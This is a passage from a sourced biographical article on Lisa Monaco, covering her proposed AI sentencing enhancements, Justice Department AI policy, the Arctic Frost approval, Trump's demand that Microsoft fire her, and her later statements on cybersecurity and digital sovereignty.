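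A fraudster who clones a chief executive's voice and phones the company's finance office to persuade an employee to transfer $300,000 would start at offense level 7 for wire fraud. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which took effect on November 1, a loss of more than $200,000 but not more than $350,000 adds 10 levels. The ranges below come from the Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025), which the 2026 amendments kept, and apply to the lowest criminal history category before any reduction for a guilty plea or a clean record.

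| Step | Without "sophisticated means" | With "sophisticated means" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level for wire fraud | 7 | 7 |
| Loss of $300,000 | +10 | +10 |
| Sophisticated means | 0 | +2 |
| Final level | 17 | 19 |
| Recommended sentence | 24–30 months | 30–37 months |

The gun statute generally requires the judge to add five years, while the enhancement raises the bottom of the range by six months and the judge may disregard it.

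Prosecutors might not get even the six months. The guidelines define sophisticated means as "especially complex or especially intricate" conduct, such as using shell companies and offshore accounts. An appeals court accepted, in an opinion published by FindLaw, that less elaborate schemes can qualify. Still, uploading a recording to a cheap voice-cloning app and typing a script is quite simple. An enhancement for using a "special skill" would be hard to apply for the same reason. Monaco worried about AI because it lets unskilled people commit serious crimes, but the available enhancements mostly punish skill and complexity.

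Defense lawyers at BakerHostetler (2024) objected that Monaco had not defined AI, named an enhancement or explained how prosecutors would decide that AI had made a crime significantly more dangerous. The term "AI" could cover anything from a scripted chatbot to software that generates video. The firm also argued that new technologies become ordinary, and that adding prison time for each one could make sentences unfairly harsh. Stellmach, Jehl and colleagues (2024), in *DOJ Puts AI in the Hot Seat*, doubted that the speech would necessarily change enforcement, given prosecutors' limited technical resources.

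The department addressed part of this problem in July 2024, when its Criminal Division asked the Sentencing Commission to consider an enhancement for crimes involving AI. According to White & Case's *DOJ Recommends AI-Specific Sentencing Enhancement*, it would cover any offense in which the defendant used AI to prepare or commit the crime or to avoid getting caught. Prosecutors would not have to show sophistication or special skill. That would fix the mismatch in the voice-cloning case, but the rule would be much broader than the one Monaco had proposed at Oxford. For example, it would apply to a swindler who asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email, even though this would not make the fraud noticeably more dangerous.

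The commission has not adopted the proposal. *U.S. Sentencing Commission* (Resch, 2026) lists the subjects of the commission's seven 2026 amendments, and AI is not among them. The commission also considered replacing its scattered rules on sophisticated means with a single rule for all kinds of offenses (Federal Register, 2025), but left the existing fraud rule in place. It did begin work on increased penalties for crimes involving drones, because Congress had ordered them (Bishop, 2026, *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*). A penalty tied to a particular technology is therefore possible, but Monaco's department had only requested one for AI. Unless Congress acts, the firearm comparison remains an argument that prosecutors can make to a judge.

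### AI policy inside the department

Monaco also announced at Oxford that the Disruptive Technology Strike Force would make AI its top priority. She had launched the strike force with the Commerce Department in 2023 to stop foreign adversaries from illegally acquiring advanced American technology. She said an Emerging Technology Board, with members from law enforcement and civil rights offices, would advise her and Garland on the department's own use of AI. The department had just appointed its first Chief AI Officer, the Princeton professor Jonathan Mayer.

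The department was already using AI to trace the sources of drugs, sort the more than a million tips the public sends the FBI each year, and organize evidence from the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Monaco said the department would have to test a system for fairness, accuracy and safety before using it to help identify a suspect or support a sentencing decision. This standard was more cautious than "existing law applies", and it was sensible because a defendant can challenge evidence in court but may never learn that software identified him.

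Monaco announced Justice AI, a six-month series of consultations with academics, companies, civil society groups and foreign officials. The consultations contributed to a report on AI in criminal justice, which the Justice Department completed in December 2024.

Monaco also extended the policy to companies. In March 2024 she told an American Bar Association conference that prosecutors would consider how well a company managed the risks of AI whenever they assessed its compliance program, according to Tucker's *Justice Department beefs up focus on artificial intelligence enforcement*. A compliance program is a company's internal rules and checks for preventing crime, and a good one can earn the company more lenient treatment. That September, the Criminal Division added questions about AI to its written guidance for prosecutors, such as whether a company tested its AI systems and whether people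 monitored the systems' decisions. This may have had more practical effect than the sentencing threat, because it gave law-abiding companies a reason to act before anything went wrong.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, ending the mandate behind the Justice AI report. That April, his budget office told agencies to keep a chief AI officer, so that role survived. It is unclear whether the Emerging Technology Board or the strike force's AI priority also survived.

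### Arctic Frost

Monaco's most disputed decision, which she wrote in a single line, concerned an FBI investigation named Arctic Frost. After the 2020 election, Trump supporters in several states that Biden had won signed certificates presenting themselves as their states' electors. In a four-page memo dated April 4, 2022, FBI Director Christopher Wray asked Garland to approve a full investigation. A department rule dating from Trump's first term required the Attorney General to personally approve sensitive cases of this kind.

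According to Fox News, Monaco wrote "Merrick- I recommend you approve" on the memo and added her initials and the date, April 5. Garland signed it the same day, and the FBI formally opened the case on April 13. The Washington Times (2025) attributed the note to Wray, but the Washington Examiner's *Garland, Wray signed off on memo that greenlit Arctic Frost investigation* (2025) also attributes it to Monaco, which is more plausible because Wray was requesting the approval.

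Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, released the memo in October 2025. The Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley (2025) argued that the three officials had approved a major case based on limited detail, and that investigators later used it to obtain information about dozens of Republican individuals and groups, including at least nine members of Congress. The Office of Sen. Ron Johnson added that an FBI supervisor, Timothy Thibault, had written the opening document himself, breaking a bureau rule against approving one's own work. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Senator Ted Cruz called the investigation "a modern Watergate".

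One argument for opening the investigation is that the FBI had to meet a low standard. A full investigation requires specific facts indicating that a federal crime may have occurred, which is far less than the evidence needed for a charge. Even The Federalist (2025), in an article that called the investigation corrupt, quoted the memo's statement that the FBI had such a factual basis. Wray relied on news reports and public statements, but this was only a minor weakness because the certificates were public knowledge. Investigators did not know who had organized them or whether those people had meant to deceive Congress. Thibault's role is a fair criticism of the field office, but a weaker one of the final decision, which three senior officials above him reviewed.

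Much of the later criticism concerns phone records that investigators sought after Special Counsel Jack Smith took over the case in November 2022. The records showed whom members of Congress had called, but not what they said. Smith told a House committee that collecting such records was common in complex investigations (Lucas, 2026, *Documents Shed New Light on How Far the ‘Arctic Frost’ Probe Reached*). That defends his methods rather than the April 2022 decision to begin. Monaco's recommendation on that decision looks sound, although a five-word note does not show how hard she questioned the request. Smith charged Trump in 2023 and dropped the case after Trump won the 2024 election, so no jury weighed the evidence.

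Garland resigned at noon on January 20, 2025, as Trump returned to office. Monaco served as acting Attorney General for a few hours that afternoon, then resigned.

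## Microsoft and the dispute over her appointment, since 2025

In March 2025, two months after Monaco left the Justice Department, President Trump revoked her security clearance. That summer she joined Microsoft as president of global affairs. She represents the company to governments and international organizations, mainly on cybersecurity, AI governance and digital sovereignty (a state's ability to control the data, computing and software it depends on). The Stack reported that in her first months she met officials and customers in Britain and Denmark and spoke with European leaders in Brussels. Microsoft says she has no part in its dealings with the US federal government, although the Aspen Security Forum describes her as leading the company's dealings with governments "around the world".

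Sources disagree about when she started, probably because some give the date of the news rather than her first day. Telangana Today, an Indian newspaper, reported that she joined in May. *Cross-party politics* (Roach, 2025) reported the appointment on June 4. Fortune's *Meet Lisa Monaco, the 57-year-old Microsoft executive Trump wants fired* (Smith, 2025) gives a July start, based on her LinkedIn profile. July is the best supported. In August she posted about her "first 50 days", which means she had started by about July 12.

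At about the same time, Microsoft promoted C.J. Mahoney, a trade official in Trump's first term, to general counsel. GeekWire described the two moves as "bolstering its political muscle". Roach relayed the view that the company wanted to work with both parties.

### Trump's demand that Microsoft fire her

On September 26, 2025, Trump wrote on Truth Social that Microsoft "should immediately terminate the employment of Lisa Monaco". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Microsoft to Fire Former Biden Aide Lisa Monaco* (2025) described the demand as one of a series of moves against former officials Trump considered political opponents. The Justice Department had indicted James Comey, the former FBI director, the day before Trump's post.

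Mediaite's *Trump Rages At Private Company To Fire Employee* reproduces Trump's post, in which he argued that Monaco had access to "Highly Sensitive Information", that Microsoft held major government contracts, and that her past conduct made her a "menace to U.S. National Security". It is unclear what prompted the post. *Trump calls for firing of Microsoft president of global affairs* (Halverson, 2025) reports that the Fox Business anchor Maria Bartiromo had shared a July article about Monaco's new job earlier that day. The activist Laura Loomer said that she had alerted Trump.

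Trump did not say what information he meant. If he meant classified information, he had already dealt with the problem on March 21, when Trump (2025), in *Memorandum on Rescinding Security Clearances and Access to Classified Information*, ordered agencies to end her access and to notify any private employer through which she held a clearance. Microsoft also stores sensitive government data that is not classified, but Trump offered no evidence that an executive who deals with foreign governments could read it. In 2026 the company told ProPublica that Monaco "does not work on any federal government contracts" and has no oversight of its federal business. This is only Microsoft's account, given months after the demand, but it contradicts the idea that her job gave her a role in the contracts.

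Trump was right about Microsoft's government contracts. The Justice and Energy departments and much of the defense industry rely on the company's cloud services, and a recent agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, could save the government $3.1 billion in a year. Those contracts make security at Microsoft important, but they are not evidence about Monaco. Trump did not threaten to cancel any of them, but mentioning them gave more force to his demand that Microsoft fire her.

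Trump blamed her for the investigations of Russian election interference, the January 6 attack and the classified documents at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida home. He also cited a dispute over Biden's use of an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. Some of these connections are real. Monaco was Deputy Attorney General when the Justice Department investigated the attack and the documents, and in January 2022 she confirmed on CNN that prosecutors were looking at the false electoral certificates. Her recommendation to approve Arctic Frost became public only in October 2025, after Trump's post.

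Supervising those investigations does not show that she would mishandle secrets. Trump accused her of abusing her office but supplied no proof. With proof, a defender of the demand could argue that someone who had used federal power against a political opponent should not be trusted near government data.

Trump also cited the loss of Monaco's clearance, which Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard had announced earlier in March, according to CBS News' *Tulsi Gabbard says she canceled security clearances for top Biden aides*. The March 21 memorandum names 15 people, including Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, and also covers the rest of Biden's family. The only reason in it, applied to all of them, is that their access was no longer "in the national interest", and it contains no finding about Monaco. Trump was therefore using his own unexplained decision as evidence that she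 was dangerous. He also exaggerated that decision when he wrote that the government had banned her from all federal properties, since the memorandum only ended her unescorted access to secure facilities.

One of the 15, Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, challenged the memorandum successfully. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore Zaid's clearance. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025) quotes the judge calling the revocation "retribution" for Zaid's work for clients who had complained about the government. The Justice Department appealed, arguing that the Constitution leaves decisions about access to secrets to the executive branch and that judges should not second-guess them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026). Law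 & Crime reported that the appeals court had taken up the case.

The ruling protects only Zaid (Cappelletti, 2025, *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*). If Monaco sued, it would help her only in part, because the judge found that the government had punished Zaid for representing clients, whereas Trump's complaint about Monaco concerns what she did in office.

Microsoft declined to comment on the demand, and Monaco did not respond on LinkedIn, where she was otherwise active. The Stack contrasted this with Intel's response when Trump called for the resignation of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, in August 2025. Intel publicly backed Tan within hours, and Trump praised him after a series of meetings. Microsoft avoided a public argument with a major customer but left its new executive undefended. Monaco was still president of global affairs on September 25, 2026,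 almost a year after the post, when GZERO Media interviewed her for *How can AI help defend against cyberattacks?* (2026). It is not publicly known whether Microsoft reassured the White House in private or Trump lost interest.

Federal prosecutors in Florida are separately investigating former officials who investigated Trump, on the theory that they took part in a "grand conspiracy" against him. PBS News' *Trump's 'grand conspiracy' probe presses on with subpoenas* (2026) reported in September that the inquiry was continuing after its lead prosecutor left. No reliable report places Monaco in it.

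### Criticism over Microsoft's government cloud

Other critics objected to the appointment because of Microsoft's earlier dealings with the Justice Department. ProPublica investigated Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, a version of Microsoft's email and office software for sensitive government work. FedRAMP, a federal program, checks the security of such services. From 2020 its reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers, but they never received the detail they wanted. Microsoft blamed the lack of a standard for such diagrams. FedRAMP authorized the product in December 2024 despite "a lack of confidence" in assessing its security, largely because many agencies were already using it.

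The Justice Department had helped create that situation. It adopted GCC High in early 2020, which encouraged other agencies to follow. Melinda Rogers, who became the department's chief information officer, later pressed FedRAMP to approve the product. Microsoft hired both Rogers and Monaco in 2025.

The case against Monaco is much weaker than the case against Rogers, though the Washington Examiner's *Biden officials who backed Microsoft software breached by China* (2026) treats them as parts of one story. The department adopted GCC High more than a year before Monaco became Deputy Attorney General. According to ProPublica, the Chinese hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper product, in 2023. The Examiner conceded that Monaco's role was less direct than Rogers's.

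Her clearest connection is through the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. In 2021 Monaco announced that the department would use it to pursue contractors who failed to meet cybersecurity standards, but there is no public sign that it brought such a case against Microsoft. Geoffrey Cain of the Tech Integrity Project told the Examiner that the department had a "structural conflict of interest", because it was promoting a product while also responsible for prosecuting companies that misrepresented their security.

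That is a reasonable criticism of the department, but it is harder to apply to Monaco, since Microsoft was on her 2021 recusal list and ethics rules may have kept her from pursuing the company. Microsoft said there was "absolutely no connection" between the two hirings and the approval of GCC High. The usual concern remains that the prospect of a job with a large contractor may make officials lenient, but nothing public shows that it influenced Monaco.

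### AI, cyberattacks and unequal access

Monaco has made several of her public statements for Microsoft on Global Stage, a series that GZERO Media produces in partnership with the company. The statements are good evidence of her views, but a program her employer helps produce is not a very demanding test of them.

At the Paris Peace Forum in late 2025, Monaco said attackers were working "at a speed and scale often fueled by AI" that she had not seen before. According to GZERO Media's *How AI is transforming cybersecurity*, she said half of cyber incidents now involved ransomware or extortion, and that attacks companies once treated as a business risk had become "a societal challenge" because they could shut down hospitals and other critical systems. She wanted governments, companies and civil society to "pool our resources, pool our expertise".

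This continues her work on ransomware at the Justice Department, where hospitals had been among Hive's victims. Pooling makes sense because an attack on one organization can warn others, and no single company or government sees every attack. But much of the shared risk comes from the products of a few suppliers, including her employer. ProPublica reported that the Russian hackers who broke into federal agencies in 2020 exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product that the company had declined to fix for years, despite warnings from one of its engineers. Microsoft has defended that decision, saying it weighs many factors. Monaco had threatened careless contractors with lawsuits when she was Deputy Attorney General, but in Paris she emphasized cooperation. The two approaches are compatible, though a Microsoft executive has an obvious reason to prefer cooperation.

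On March 25, 2026, she joined a panel at UN headquarters in New York on the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. According to GZERO Media's *How can we fix the AI divide?*, she said that more than 700 million people lack electricity, billions are offline, and AI use is growing about twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South. She called for AI models that work in more languages, digital skills training, and partnerships between governments and industry. Progress in these areas could create a "flywheel", in which wider use attracts more investment and makes further use easier.

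She also argued that "people won't use technology that they don't trust", and GZERO Media's *Could AI deepen global inequality or help close the gap?* (2026) presents trust as her central argument. But her own figures point to more basic obstacles, since a village without electricity cannot use AI even if its people trust it. The other panelists emphasized cost more. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the UN's telecommunications agency, noted that internet access can cost a large share of a monthly income in many developing countries. India's UN ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, credited his country's progress to much cheaper mobile data and digital systems built by the state. Trust probably matters more once people can afford the technology, and it matters especially to governments choosing a supplier.

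### Digital sovereignty

European governments have two main reasons to doubt American suppliers. American courts can order a US company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Europe. The US government could also use sanctions to make a company stop serving a foreign customer. A ministry that runs its email, files and AI systems on Microsoft's cloud could therefore lose its privacy or its ability to work because of a decision made in the United States.

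Two events in September 2025 illustrated the problem. On September 25, Microsoft announced that it had cut off certain cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit accused of storing surveillance data on Palestinian civilians. The decision showed that Microsoft could withdraw services from part of a foreign state. The next day, Trump demanded that the company fire Monaco, the executive responsible for reassuring foreign governments. Microsoft has kept her in the job, which is some evidence that it can resist political pressure, although keeping an employee is easier than defying a court order.

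At the UN, Monaco proposed judging technology by how a company behaves rather than where it is based. She pointed to the Trusted Technology Alliance, a group of technology companies committed to transparent governance, secure supply chains and data protection. She said those standards should define trusted technology wherever companies build it.

That would be a useful test of a careless or dishonest supplier. It is a weaker answer to European fears about Washington, because a company could meet all the alliance's standards and still have to obey an American court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, addressed that risk more directly in April 2025, before Monaco arrived. He promised to protect European customers' data from American political interference and said the company was "prepared to go to court", though it could lose there. A European supplier would reduce the legal risk, but replacing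 Microsoft would be expensive and could leave a government with worse software.

Monaco discussed digital sovereignty in Berlin on May 5, 2026, with John Reyels, who directs digital and cyber policy at the German foreign ministry. Microsoft hosted the event at its office in cooperation with the Aspen Institute Germany (Microsoft, *Digital Sovereignty in Practice*, 2026). In its announcement, the institute described a trade-off between subsidies, duplicated capacity and slower innovation on one side and exposure to coercion on the other. It argued that cooperation between Europe and the United States would lower the costs. This was the hosts' position, which suits an American supplier, and not necessarily Monaco's. On July 15 she joined Wolfgang Schmidt, a former head of the German chancellery, and Kaupo Rosin, the head of Estonia's foreign intelligence service, at the Aspen Security Forum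 for the panel *The New Security Imperative: Digital Resilience Through Integration*.

Other Microsoft executives have spoken on the same subjects. The company's AI responsibility chief said that AI sovereignty "doesn't mean doing it alone" (Euronews, 2026, *‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief*). In July 2026 Smith complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, after sudden export-control moves affecting Anthropic and OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith*). In October he called for global AI regulation, with an emergency brake for developers and reports of incidents (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). Monaco argued in 2024 that existing law covers most crimes committed with AI, but her argument concerned people who misuse AI and leaves open what safety rules its developers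 should follow.
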